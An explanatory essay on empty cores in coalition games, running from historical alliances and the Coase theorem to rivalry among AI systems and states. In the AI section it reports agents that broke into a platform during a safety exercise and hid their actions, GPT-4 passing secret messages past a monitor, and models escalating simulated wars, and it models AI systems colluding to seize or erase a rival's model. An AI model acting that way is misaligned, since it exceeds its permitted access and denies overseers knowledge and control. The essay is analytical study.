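A dispute may also be recorded as having only two participants even though they avoided war because they feared that a third state would intervene. A dispute with six participants may have only two sides, with no prospect of anyone changing partners. Participant counts are therefore weak evidence about empty cores, even if more participants do make war more likely.

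### Systems of three great powers

In *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, Motin (2024) examines periods when exactly three great powers dominated an international system. He argues that these systems are more warlike than those with two great powers or more than three, because if two of the three combine, the third has no other great power to ally with. He also expects the two weaker powers to ally against the strongest, and the survivors to rush to seize the territory of any power that collapses.

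His three cases are the kingdoms of the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BC, China's Three Kingdoms in the third century AD, and the later part of China's Northern and Southern Dynasties in the sixth century. He counts only *central wars*, meaning intense wars that involve most of the great powers and may threaten the survival of at least one. Records from these periods are too poor for a reliable count of smaller conflicts.

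Motin chose the cases because they had three great powers, not because they had many wars, which avoids one obvious bias. The cases also differ in geography, culture and military technique. But three cases are very few for comparing how often wars occur, and two come from China. The result also depends on what counts as a great power. Some scholars treat China, the Soviet Union and the United States as three great powers in the later Cold War. Motin leaves out this period because China lacked a nuclear force that could survive a first strike. Including it would have added a system that never had a war among all three. He also leaves out Randall Schweller's example of Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States before and during the Second World War, which would have favored his argument.

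Three great powers do not guarantee an empty core. Motin illustrates his reasoning with powers that have 9, 6 and 3 units of strength, so the two weaker ones together only equal the strongest. If winning requires more strength than the other side, the strongest has a veto, and the only division in the core gives it the whole prize.

Motin argues that the weakest power should still join the second against the strongest. If they won and divided the strongest power's resources, the second would have 12 units and the weakest would have 6, double its original strength. If the weakest instead helped the strongest defeat the second, it would have only 5 units against the strongest power's 13. Motin acknowledges that even the better outcome would be worrying, because the weakest would face a former ally twice as strong as itself.

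The Three Kingdoms show both the attraction of such an alliance and its weakness. Shu and Wu, the two smaller kingdoms, generally cooperated against Wei, the strongest. In 219, Wu's forces seized Jing Province from Shu, and Shu's ruler went to war to avenge the loss. After Wu defeated him in 222, the two kingdoms restored their alliance. Here a change of partners did lead to war, while Wei still threatened both kingdoms.

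### The partitions of Poland

Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria took all the territory of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth without fighting one another over it. Yet Prussia had fought both Austria and Russia in the Seven Years' War, which ended in 1763, and it fought Austria again over Bavaria in 1778 and 1779.

If any two of Russia, Prussia and Austria could easily have taken Poland from the third, the core would have been empty. The coalitions did change from one partition to the next.

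- In 1772, all three took a share. Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, and Austria feared its gains there. Frederick the Great of Prussia promoted a division of Polish land as a way to satisfy everyone.
- In 1793, Russia and Prussia took more land, while Austria, which was at war with France, received nothing. Prussia had signed an alliance with Poland only three years earlier.
- In January 1795, Russia and Austria agreed on how to divide what was left without including Prussia. They also promised to support each other if Prussia resisted. Prussia gave way later that year and handed over Kraków, which its troops had occupied.

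The second partition of Poland excluded Austria, and the agreement that shaped the third excluded Prussia. Each time, the excluded state accepted the result. Coalitions can therefore be unstable without the rivals going to war, as the theory allows when the losing side can concede.

The partitions were still violent. Polish forces fought Russia in 1792 and rose against Russia and Prussia in 1794. The three powers avoided fighting one another, but Poland was a fourth actor that they never compensated.

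The core may not have been empty. Russia took part in every partition, and Prussia and Austria never combined to shut it out. If nobody could have taken Polish land without Russia's consent, Russia had a veto, and the core would have given it the whole prize, but it ended up with roughly 62% of the territory and 45% of the population. Alternatively, an equal division would have been stable if a war among the three would have cost more than a third of what Poland was worth to them. Either explanation is plausible, and because no such war took place, historians cannot observe what each pair would have won.

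The division did not last. Napoleon took much of the Polish land from Prussia and Austria, and after his defeat the victors had to divide it again. At the Congress of Vienna, Russia wanted most of Poland and supported Prussia's claim to Saxony. Austria, Britain and France signed a secret defensive alliance against them in January 1815, and Russia and Prussia accepted less. The new borders between Russia, Prussia and Austria in Poland then lasted, with small changes, until the First World War. Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 but took none of its Polish land.

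A similar dispute in the Balkans ended in war. In 1913, Bulgaria, Greece and Serbia had just defeated the Ottoman Empire and disagreed over how to divide Macedonia. Greece and Serbia allied to keep most of it for themselves. Prussia had given way to a hostile pair in 1795, but Bulgaria attacked both allies at the end of June. Its leaders seem to have expected a limited attack to improve their bargaining position. Romania and the Ottoman Empire then attacked Bulgaria, which lost much of what it had gained. The Greek-Serbian alliance created the crisis, but Bulgaria's misjudgment of how the others would respond may have turned it into a war.

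## Which arrangements can make a division hold?

When any two of three rivals can take the prize, a division lasts only if something penalizes attackers, makes peace more profitable or keeps some coalitions from forming. Economists have studied the same problem while debating whether private bargaining can deal with pollution.

### The Coase theorem and three firms

According to the Coase theorem, people affected by a harm such as pollution will agree on the most profitable arrangement if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, no matter who holds the rights. In 1981, Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen published a counterexample with two polluting factories, A and B, and a laundry, C, that suffers from the pollution. The factories owe C nothing for the harm.

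| Who makes an agreement | Their profit | Gain over operating separately |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A $3,000, B $8,000, C $24,000 | None |
| A and B | $15,000 | $4,000 |
| A and C | $31,000 | $4,000 |
| B and C | $36,000 | $4,000 |
| All three (both factories close) | $40,000 | $5,000 |

Suppose C pays the factories to close, leaving A with $4,750, B with $9,750 and C with $25,500. B and C together have $35,250 but could earn $36,000 by making their own agreement. A could then win B over with a better offer. Aivazian and Callen concluded that the firms would keep changing partners forever, even if bargaining cost nothing.

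Each pair of firms can secure four-fifths of the $5,000 that all three could gain together, more than the two-thirds it would get from an equal split. The firms are therefore in the same position as three equal armies when a war would destroy 20% of the prize. *The empty core in the Coase theorem* (Guzzini and Palestrini, 2009) calculates that a stable division would require $41,000, but the firms have only $40,000.

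In *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, a reply published the same year, Coase accepts the arithmetic but expects a different outcome. He followed the cycle of two-party deals through six rounds, with each new pair splitting its gain equally. The deals kept collapsing, but each firm's average profit settled at about $1,333 above what it would earn alone. Each firm would earn more under the agreement to close the factories, so all three have a reason to avoid the cycle. Coase does not insist on this argument, and it is weaker for armies because an actor that loses a war, unlike a firm that loses a contract, may not get another chance to compete.

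His main answer is that the contracts in the example are peculiar because anyone can break them at will. A normal contract could require each factory to pay C $10,000 for reopening, and C to pay $20,000 to whichever factory it left out of a two-party deal. Any pair that broke away would then owe the third firm $20,000 and gain at most $750. Vind (1992), in *The Empty Core or the Empty Theorem*, objects that this stability requires stopping pairs from doing what is best for them, which would be very hard to enforce by law.

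Even enforceable penalties bind only the firms that have signed. B and C could refuse the three-way contract and sign one between themselves, with its own penalties. They could then pay A to close, because that would raise total profits from $39,000 to $40,000. A would get between $3,000 and $4,000, compared with $4,750 in the original proposal. Binding contracts can therefore lead to the most profitable arrangement, as the Coase theorem predicts, but the firm left out of the first contract gets less.

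In 1997, Peter Bernholz treated the example as equivalent to a voting cycle and binding contracts as a way out of it. Coase thought that studying costless bargaining was useful only as a step towards understanding the real world, where bargaining has costs. Aivazian and Callen replied in 2003 that such costs can make the problem worse, because three parties find it harder to reach an agreement than two. Suppose three equal armies could divide a prize of 1, and any pair could secure 0.65 by fighting. An equal division would be stable, because each pair would receive about 0.67. But if negotiating the three-way treaty uses up 0.05 of the prize and forming a two-way alliance uses up only 0.01, each pair can secure 0.64. The total for the three pairs is then 1.92, which is more than twice the remaining 0.95, so the core is empty.

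Changing who holds the rights also changes the result. If the factories had to compensate C for all the harm, C could count on $40,000 whether they closed or kept operating. A stable division would then exist, but it would give C everything. Among armed actors, an outside power could do something similar by recognizing one actor's title to the prize and defending it against the other two.

### Bonds

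Penalties can also protect an equal division of the prize. Suppose each of the three actors in the majority game deposits a bond worth b with an outsider and forfeits it by joining an attack. Two attackers would gain the whole prize but lose 2b. They already hold two-thirds under an equal division, so they have no reason to attack if

1 − 2b ≤ 2/3,

which means that b must be at least 1/6. If an attack would also destroy a tenth of the prize, a bond of about 0.117 is enough.

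*Competition and the Core* (Telser, 1996) describes a similar remedy for markets with an empty core. Firms that stay outside a central market must make a payment, which they can avoid by trading inside it.

Larger bonds can protect unequal divisions too. With a bond of 1/4, every division that gives nobody more than half the prize is stable. With a bond of 1/2, even sole ownership by one actor is stable, because two attackers would forfeit as much as they could seize. The other two actors would then be worse off than under equal shares, and the bonds would keep them from gaining by an attack.

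The holder of the bonds has to be out of the attackers' reach. If two actors could seize all three bonds along with the prize, bonds of 1/6 each would raise their joint gain from attacking an equal division from 1/3 to 1/2, because they would recover their own bonds and take the victim's. The holder must also be able to tell who started the fighting, since two actors might stage an incident and blame the third. If the holder can keep forfeited bonds, it may profit from a war.

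Getting all three actors to post bonds is a separate problem. If war destroys a tenth of the prize and each actor is equally likely to be the victim, each expects 0.3 of the prize without bonds and 1/3 with them, so all three should agree to post them. But once two actors have arranged to attack the third, each of the two expects 0.45 and will refuse. The bonds must therefore be posted before any pair forms, unless an outsider can force the actors to post them.

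Guzzini and Palestrini argue that concern for reputation can partly support Coase's side of the dispute. The threat of a damaged reputation might deter an attack as a bond would, without anyone having to hold a deposit, but only if the attacker will need new partners later. When two of three actors eliminate the third, each attacker's only possible partner is the other.

### Making peace worth more

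A division can hold without a penalty if three actors at peace produce enough value that two of them could not take by force. In the majority game, this *peace dividend* must raise the value of the shared prize to at least 1.5. The cost of stability calculation reached the same total, but there an outsider supplied the extra 0.5.

For example, suppose any two of three actors can seize an oil field and earn 1 from it, but a pipeline across all three territories would raise its value. If the field is worth 1.4 with the pipeline, an equal division gives each pair 0.93, so two actors still gain by attacking the third. At 1.5, each pair gets 1, as much as it could seize, and the equal division is stable. If an attack would destroy a fifth of what the pair could seize, a total value of 1.2 is enough to make the equal division stable.

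Value helps a division hold only if it would disappear after an attack. If two actors could conquer the third and keep the pipeline running, the pipeline would make conquest more attractive. A rise in the price of oil would not help either, because it would increase the value of peace and of the spoils by the same proportion.

The dividend comes from the actors' own cooperation, so it needs no outside funding. It also needs no enforcer as long as the third actor's cooperation is essential and nobody can force it to cooperate. But a larger dividend does not guarantee that everyone benefits. If peace raises the total to 2, the division (1, 1, 0) is stable, even though Actor 3 contributes to the dividend and receives none of it. Actor 3 cannot offer either of the others a better deal, because a pair could take only 1 by force and each of the others already has 1.

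### Limiting who can act together

A different approach, for which Telser (1994), in *The Usefulness of Core Theory in Economics*, makes a case, is to restrict who may contract with whom. Suppose actors 1 and 3 can cooperate only through actor 2, perhaps because actor 2's territory lies between them. The pair {1, 3} can no longer form, so a stable division has to satisfy only two pairs:

- x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1
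- x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1

The shares add up to 1, so the first condition leaves nothing for actor 3 and the second leaves nothing for actor 1. The only stable division is (0, 1, 0). Actor 2 has become a veto actor, although it is no stronger than the others.

The result extends to any number of actors in a network with no cycles, where at most one route connects any two of them. A coalition can form only if its members are linked to one another, directly or through other members. Herings, van der Laan and Talman (2008), in *The average tree solution for cycle-free graph games*, state that the core is never empty in such a network if separate coalitions never lose by merging. They trace the result to Mamoru Kaneko and Myrna Wooders, to Le Breton, Owen and Weber (1992), in *Strongly Balanced Cooperative Games*, and to Gabrielle Demange.

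Demange's method for finding a stable division is to treat the network as a hierarchy, with any actor at the top. Each actor receives the worth of the group made up of itself and everyone below it, minus the worths of the separate groups immediately beneath it. In the line from 1 to 2 to 3, with actor 1 at the top, the shares are:

- Actor 3 has nobody below it and receives v(3) = 0.
- Actor 2 receives v(23) − v(3) = 1.
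- Actor 1 receives v(123) − v(23) = 0.

No connected coalition can do better by breaking away. Its members' shares add up to the worth of its highest member's whole group, minus the worths of the lower groups that the coalition leaves out. Because merging groups never reduces their total worth, the remainder is at least what the coalition could secure by itself.

Putting a different actor at the top can change the stable division. In an example by Herings and colleagues, actors 1 and 2 together are worth 1, actors 2 and 3 together are worth 2, and all three together are worth 2. With actor 1 or actor 2 at the top, the division is (0, 2, 0). With actor 3 at the top, it is (0, 1, 1). Herings and colleagues propose averaging the three divisions, one for each choice of top actor, which gives actor 1 nothing, actor 2 five-thirds and actor 3 one-third.

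Demange (2024) notes in *Stable outcomes in simple cooperative games* that a network with a cycle does not guarantee stability. In the earlier example of nine districts around a lake, no division could give every neighboring pair the 23.5% of the prize it expected from fighting. If districts 9 and 1 could not cooperate, the ring would become a line with eight pairs. Districts 2, 4, 6 and 8 could then receive 23.5% each, which would satisfy every pair and leave 6% for the other five districts.

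A hierarchy can make an outcome stable because it gives only certain groups the power to block a decision. *On group stability in hierarchies and networks*, a paper by Demange, suggests that this stability may be why hierarchies are so common. *Group Stability of Hierarchies in Games With Spillovers*, a later paper, extends the analysis to coalitions whose actions affect outsiders. If coalitions expect outsiders not to react, a stable outcome still exists when a coalition's actions harm outsiders, as attacks usually do, but may not exist when they benefit outsiders.

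The limit on coalitions has to be strict in the majority game. If actors 1 and 3 could secure even 0.01 together without actor 2, the pairs' worths would add up to 2.01 and the core would be empty. The limit can be looser if attackers would lose part of the prize by fighting. If each of the other two pairs would lose a tenth of the prize in an attack, a stable division exists as long as actors 1 and 3 can secure no more than 0.2 together. If they can secure exactly 0.2, the stable division is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1).

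Actors 1 and 3 lose from the restriction, so they have an incentive to get around it. Mountains or a lack of roads may keep them apart without any enforcement. Otherwise, actor 2 or an outsider acting on its behalf has to stop them from communicating and coordinating. An outsider could be more even-handed by preventing all three pairs from acting together, so that any change would need everyone's consent. Every division would then be stable, including the most unequal ones, because an actor with a large share could refuse to give any of it up.

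Another way to restrict coalitions is to put all the actors in one organization. Telser (2016) argues in *Core Theory Finds the Line between Firm and Market* that a firm can handle a situation with an empty core when a market cannot. The firm's owners vote in proportion to the value of their shares, which resolves the instability but tends to preserve the status quo. Armed rivals could do something similar by merging their forces under one command, but each would have to give up its ability to leave and fight.

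### A contract between two actors

Two actors can use a penalty to secure a prize worth 1 for themselves. Suppose actors 1 and 2 agree to take half each, and either forfeits an amount p if it leaves to join actor 3. Actor 3 would otherwise get nothing, so it could offer a defector almost the whole prize. The defector would keep almost 1 − p, so the agreement holds against any offer if p is at least 1/2. An unequal split requires a larger penalty for the partner with the smaller share. If the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, that penalty must be at least 0.6.

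This penalty is three times the smallest bond that protects an equal three-way division, but the contract needs only two signatures and gives each signer half the prize instead of a third. If all contracts are enforceable, the actors may therefore race to find a partner before anyone proposes a three-way agreement, and the one left without a partner gets nothing.

The abandoned partner cannot collect the penalty by force, because the defector and actor 3 are stronger together. So either an outsider must collect it, or each partner must hand over something valuable in advance. If the abandoned partner receives the full 1/2, it loses nothing from the betrayal.

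The contract settles who will share the prize, but it need not cause a war, because actor 3 can concede instead of fighting.

### Why a defense pact needs a fourth actor

A mutual defense pact cannot protect one of three actors from the other two. If all three promise to defend one another and actors 1 and 2 then attack actor 3, the only actors who promised to help are the attackers. A pact between actors 1 and 3 would cover an attack by actor 2 alone, but actor 2 cannot win without a partner. The useful part of such a pact is actor 1's promise not to become that partner, and that promise holds only if breaking it carries a penalty.

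A defense guarantee can work if it comes from an outsider with no claim to the prize. Suppose a fourth actor, as strong as each of the others, will fight on the victim's side, and a battle of two against two is an even gamble. The two attackers can then expect at most half the prize, less than the two-thirds they hold together under equal shares. Even a two-thirds chance that the fourth actor will intervene is enough to deter an attack if fighting destroys nothing. If fighting destroys a tenth of the prize, a chance of about 52% is enough.

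The guarantor would suffer losses in any war and receives none of the prize, so the contestants may doubt its promise. If it wants a share, it becomes a fourth contestant, and three of the four can combine against the other. Under equal shares, those three hold three-quarters of the prize. If they are certain to win, the core is empty whenever a war would destroy less than a quarter of the prize.

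With four contestants, though, defense pacts can protect an equal division in a way that they cannot with three. Suppose actors 1 and 2 promise to defend each other, and so do actors 3 and 4. Any three actors who attack the fourth must then include its ally. If fighting destroys nothing, a penalty on that ally worth 1/4 of the prize removes the profit from the attack. Without such a penalty the pacts may fail, as Poland's did when its ally Prussia joined the partition of 1793.

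Reputation is also more useful with four actors. After three of them eliminate the fourth, each survivor still needs a partner to avoid being eliminated next, and all three know which of them betrayed its ally.

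## Do these results apply to AI systems and to states competing over AI?

The earlier models apply in principle to anything that can fight and form alliances, including AI systems. Three equal rivals have an empty core if they contest a single prize, if any two can take it from the third without losing much, and if owning it does not make the winner too strong to attack. Rival AI systems could meet all these conditions. States competing for a lead in AI are less likely to, mainly because a war between nuclear powers could easily destroy more than the prize is worth.

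### Where the core appears in research on AI

Research on conflict between AI systems mostly starts from the two-sided theory of war. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), a research agenda on preventing destructive conflict between powerful AI systems, lists Fearon's three causes of war but considers private information and the lack of credible commitments the most plausible. As in Powell's lottery argument, two countries that trust the same war simulator could settle a dispute over an indivisible territory by giving it to the winner of a simulated war. Clifton also asks which distributions of power carry the least risk of catastrophe, a question that involves many actors, but he does not use the core to analyze it.

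*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) surveys the dangers that arise when many AI systems interact. It counts an outcome as conflict if some alternative would make at least one agent better off and none worse off. Its discussion of conflict mentions cooperative game theory only as a way to divide the gains from a joint project and does not use the core.

By that definition, a destructive war over a prize is a conflict, but if two of three actors seize the prize without destroying anything, that is not a conflict, because the pair gains exactly what the third loses. The seizure is closer to what Hammond and colleagues call collusion, which usually means secretive cooperation between some parties at the expense of others.

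*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) applies the core to agents that cannot interact but have reason to cooperate because their decisions are correlated. It treats as an important requirement for any compromise that no group would gain by breaking away. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for choosing a compromise, can fail this requirement even when other compromises meet it. These agents bargain over mutual benefits, not over a prize that some of them could seize.

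Computer scientists also use the core to analyze programs that pursue goals, and *Characterising and Verifying the Core in Concurrent Multi-Player Mean-Payoff Games* (2023) presents this approach as especially relevant to cooperative AI. Whether the core is empty can depend on how a coalition expects outsiders to react. In *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023), the core is never empty under a cautious definition, in which a coalition breaks away only if its members gain no matter what the others do.

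Caution of this kind would also change the majority game if the third actor could destroy the prize before losing it. For example, two AI systems might want to seize a third system's trained model, but the third might be able to erase it first. If the pair expects the worst, it expects to gain nothing by attacking, so every division is stable. The core is still empty if the pair thinks the third would rather surrender the model than erase it.

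The calculations below apply the Bondareva–Shapley theorem and related results directly to rivals in AI. They do not come from the works just described.

### Agents that share a task

Much of the work that applies the core to AI is about dividing credit or payment. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) uses the least core to set payments for people whose work contributes to AI-generated content. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which three agents are worth 10, 10 and 4 alone, the pairs are worth 26, 16 and 16, and all three together are worth 36. The pairs' total of 58 is well below twice 36, so there are many stable ways to divide the credit.

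*Improving Network Threat Detection* (2025) describes three language-model agents that work together to detect attacks on a computer network. One builds a graph of the available information, one classifies threats and one interprets the results. The model assumes that the agents complement one another, in the sense that

v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T)

for any two coalitions S and T. Games with this property always have a core. The majority game does not have it. If S is {1, 2} and T is {2, 3}, the left side is 1 + 0 and the right side is 1 + 1. The third agent in the detection task contributes an ability that the others lack, but a third actor who joins two that can already take the prize only adds another claim to it.

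Language models also do not always form stable groups. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports 2,400 trials in which GPT-4, Claude-3 and Llama-3, models from 2023 and 2024, chose whom to work with. The agents reached a stable arrangement in 41.8% of cases with standard prompts, 58.4% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and 73.2% with a prompt that guided them through a comparison of possible groups.

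Guo and colleagues call an arrangement stable if no agent would prefer to move to another group by itself, and they assume that each group shares its value equally. By this test, a union of all three actors is stable even in the majority game, because an actor that leaves alone gives up a third of the prize and gets nothing. Two actors that leave together get half each, but the test does not count joint departures. Guo and colleagues also define core stability, which counts them, but the success rates are based on the weaker test.

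Large groups of AI agents can also cooperate in an attack. In 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done, according to Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The incident does not show how rivals would divide what they seized. The theory treats many agents as one actor if they pursue one objective and have nothing to divide among themselves.

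### Promises that others can verify

AI systems may be able to make commitments that people cannot. Hammond and colleagues give the example of a system that reliably erases private information after using it. They call the ability to make such commitments "dual-use" because it could also make threats more credible.

Clifton worries that AI systems, or the people in charge of them, will rush to commit to aggressive demands. He compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. An early commitment is less useful when any two of three systems can take the prize. Suppose system 1 binds itself never to accept less than 0.6 of the prize. A partner could then get at most 0.4, so systems 2 and 3 will prefer to take half each and leave system 1 with nothing.

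A system that limits its demand is more attractive to partners, but another system can undercut it. If system 1 makes a binding promise to ask for no more than 0.4, system 2 can promise to ask for no more than 0.3. They may keep undercutting each other until system 3, which has made no such promise, can keep almost the whole prize.

A promise never to join a pair against the third system has a different effect. If only system 1 makes it, systems 2 and 3 are the only pair that can still form, and the only stable divisions leave system 1 with nothing. If systems 1 and 2 both make it, no pair can form, because every pair includes at least one of them, and every division is stable. Two promises are enough to protect all three systems, but the first system to promise is exposed until another does the same. A conditional promise, which takes effect only if another system makes the same one, would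 remove that danger.

Verifiable commitments also let two AI systems promise to split the prize and never attack each other, which removes the fear of betrayal that can keep a weak system from helping to exclude a third. Such commitments therefore stabilize an agreement among all three if the systems make them before any pair has arranged to exclude the third, but they help a pair keep the third out once it has made that arrangement.

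### Readable source code

Some theorists hope that AI systems will cooperate by reading one another's code. Clifton describes Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 model, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. Tennenholtz applied it to the prisoner's dilemma, where both players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. Cooperation is stable if both submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, because a player who submits anything else loses the other's cooperation.

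The idea can be extended to three systems that want to share a prize equally. Each submits a program with two instructions:

- If all three programs match, take a third of the prize.
- If exactly one program differs, join the other matching program, take the whole prize and split it equally.

When the systems split the prize equally and can read each other's code, none can gain by changing its program alone, because the other two would exclude it. But systems 1 and 2 can both switch to a program that takes the prize for the two of them. System 3 can predict the attack by reading the new code, but it is too weak to stop them. Clifton observes that work on programs that read each other's code has mostly considered two players who meet once.

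Transparency would help the third system more if it exposed the plan early enough for a counter-offer. Hidden communication between the other two would take away that chance. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 passed secret messages to another model undetected 26% of the time, even though an equally capable model was monitoring the exchange. GPT-4 is now an old model, so this figure does not measure what current systems can do. Transparency also has a more basic limit, which Clifton illustrates with two robots that must each press a button. Even if each can read the other's program, neither can be sure that the other will physically carry it out.

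Similar code may also affect who cooperates with whom. Hammond and colleagues discuss the argument that a system facing a near copy of itself should expect the copy to make the same choice. Suppose all three rivals are copies and reason this way. If one tries to form a pair, it should expect the others to try as well, and each has an equal chance of being left out. Each can then expect at most a third of the prize, and less if fighting destroys some of it, so equal sharing is at least as good. But if only systems 1 and 2 are copies, the same reasoning helps them cooperate against system 3.

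### Merging goals

Rivals that can change their own goals could combine into a single system. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* suggests helping AI developers reach agreements, perhaps including ones to build a joint system. If three systems merge into one that gives equal weight to each of their original goals, no separate actors remain to form a pair or divide the prize.

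If systems 1 and 2 merge before taking the prize, system 3 can no longer win one of them over with a better offer, as it could in the ordinary majority game. The cycle of changing coalitions therefore ends with system 3 excluded, and the merged system can take the prize.

This need not lead to fighting, because the merged system and system 3 now have a two-sided dispute. They can settle it peacefully if fighting is destructive and they agree on each side's chance of winning. But if the merged system is certain to win, system 3 can keep no more than the amount an attack would destroy. A merger between two systems may therefore make war less likely but leave the third with almost nothing.

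Clifton's war simulator works in a similar way. If a real attack would destroy 20% of the prize, two of three equal systems can credibly threaten the third, since they would get 80% by attacking but only two-thirds under an equal division. A simulation would let the third concede without a war, but it would not protect the third's share. If a real attack would destroy 40%, the third can refuse the simulation, because the other two would get only 60% by attacking, which is less than their two-thirds under an equal division.

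### Language models in three-way negotiations

Researchers have begun using language models to test three-way bargaining. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had one model play three representatives, each instructed to get the best payoff for its own group. One representative chose a plan from a menu, and all three then voted on it. If the plan failed, every group received a known fallback payoff.

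OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, played 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted. Each game produced two final votes under each voting rule, and each menu contained one plan that would benefit everyone. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 proposals passed, and each left one group worse off than the fallback. Requiring all three groups to agree prevented exclusion, but only two of 24 proposals passed, both of which benefited everyone.

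Ali then tested Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in 60 games that required unanimity. One of these games had the following menu.

| Plan | Proposer | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan requested by the second group | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Plan the proposer chose | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |

The second group rejected the proposer's choice, and everyone received the fallback. In all 60 games, the group that stood to lose from the proposer's favorite plan had asked for one that would benefit everyone, but such a plan passed in only six. The number rose to 31 when the proposer also saw how many groups would gain from each plan. Two of the four plans on each menu benefited everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have offered one about half the time. Voters approved every mutually beneficial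 plan they saw, so the failure came from the choice of proposal.

Ali did not calculate the core, but the menu in the table is enough to calculate it. Suppose any two groups could put any of these plans into effect. Without side payments, the plan worth 77, 33 and 71 is stable. It gives the proposer and the third group their highest payoffs on the menu, and every pair includes at least one of them, so no pair has another plan that both members would prefer. The core is therefore not empty, even though the second group loses.

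The result would change if the groups could transfer points to one another. The proposer and the third group could secure 148 points between them, the second and third groups 118, and the proposer and the second group 110. For every pair to receive at least what it could secure on its own, the three groups would need a total of 188 points, half the sum of those figures. They can earn at most 181, so the core would be empty. Whether a stable agreement was possible therefore depends on whether the groups could make such transfers, and exclusion under majority rule is not enough to show that it was impossible.

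Ali's games also ended after one final offer, so an excluded group had no chance to bid for a new partner. The same model played all three roles, and the groups could make mutual gains, which rivals who only divide a prize cannot. Testing whether language models go through the same cycle of changing pairs would require repeated rounds of open bidding, as in Tremewan and Vanberg's experiment with people.

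The board game Diplomacy has more room for shifting alliances. Seven players represent European powers before the First World War, negotiate in private and then move their forces at the same time. They may break any promise. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) introduced a test in which the tested model plays France, while Devstral-Small, a small open model, plays the other six powers. Each model played 20 games with three rounds of negotiation, and games could last until 1925 on the game's calendar. Larger models scored higher on average.

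OpenAI's o3 usually built a large army but stayed on good terms with the other players. It outscored Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by 3.1 points when the players could not communicate. Its lead was only 0.65 points when they could negotiate, which is small enough to be due to chance. Commitments made in negotiation may have held o3 back.

These results measure how well one model plays against six copies of a weaker one, not whether coalitions would last among equally capable rivals. Diplomacy also differs from the majority game because conquered territory supports more armies, so early gains make a player more dangerous. In a 2024 experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, language models controlled eight simulated states. All five models escalated conflicts in some form, even when peaceful options were available, but escalation alone does not show whether any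 division among the states would have been stable.

### Is a lead in AI a single prize?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that no superpower will accept a large disadvantage in AI. A rival with far more powerful AI could use it as a weapon or lose control of it, and either would threaten other states' survival. They therefore expect states to disable threatening AI projects. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

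Only one state can be in the lead, so if states want the lead itself, it resembles an indivisible prize. Many benefits of AI are easier to share. States can divide revenue or computing power, and several can use the same medical discovery. They all benefit from avoiding an uncontrollable system. The more these shared benefits matter compared with being ahead, the less the competition resembles the majority game.

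Sabotage also differs from seizing territory because it destroys a rival's project instead of transferring it. Suppose three states each have an AI project worth a third of the total, and two of them can disable the third's project at a joint cost of 0.05 of the total. If each project is valuable only for what it produces, the attackers gain nothing and lose 0.05. If they also gain influence worth half of what their rival loses, their net gain is about 0.12. In this example, the core is empty whenever the attackers gain more than 15% of the value of the project they disable.

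The threat of retaliation can make a division stable. Under MAIM, a single state can disable a rival's project, so a victim may be able to damage both attackers. Even if two states could otherwise be sure of taking everything, an equal three-way division is stable when retaliation would destroy at least a third of the total. This holds only if the victim can still retaliate after an attack or can detect the attack before it takes effect.

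*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether MAIM would work. Part of the progress in AI comes from better algorithms and hardware, and sabotaging individual projects seems unlikely to stop those improvements. States may also learn to protect their projects from cyberattacks and other sabotage. Deterrence would then depend on the threat of missile strikes, which the paper considers dangerously unstable.

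If three rival states can easily sabotage each other's AI projects, two of them can more easily gain by attacking the third, so a stable division is less likely to exist. If the projects are so well protected that only missiles can disable them, attacking a nuclear power becomes so dangerous that equal shares are probably stable, but a mistake would be much more destructive.

States can also exclude a rival without attacking it. If two states were the only suppliers of advanced computer chips, they could refuse to sell any to a third at little cost to themselves. The danger of nuclear war would not deter them, and the core could be empty. This would work only if they gained more from excluding the third state than they lost in sales.

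### When the lead protects its owner

A large lead in AI might make its owner stronger than all its rivals together. Among three otherwise equal actors, a prize that at least doubles its owner's strength is secure once one actor holds all of it. If advanced AI had this effect, the competition would have stable outcomes, but one state would be dominant in each of them.

The other states would then have a reason to act before the leader became too strong. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, for example, expect states to disable threatening projects. But two states that stop the leader still have to deal with each other. If one of them could gain a secure lead soon afterwards, the other might refuse to help, as a weak ally does when it expects a stronger partner to turn on it.

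So far, no state appears to be too far ahead in AI for others to catch up. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

### What could middle powers do?

In May 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the United States and China the world's "two AI superpowers", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. If no third state can compete with them, two-sided bargaining theory may be a better guide than the majority game. Weaker states still matter if their combined strength exceeds the gap between the two leaders.

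Suppose the leaders have strengths of 10 and 9, three middle powers have a strength of 1 each, and the stronger side always takes the whole prize without loss. The stronger leader can win with any two middle powers, the weaker leader can win with all three, and the two leaders can win together. No state belongs to every winning coalition, so the core is empty. If the middle powers had a strength of 0.3 each, the stronger leader could defeat everyone else combined, and the only stable division would give it everything.

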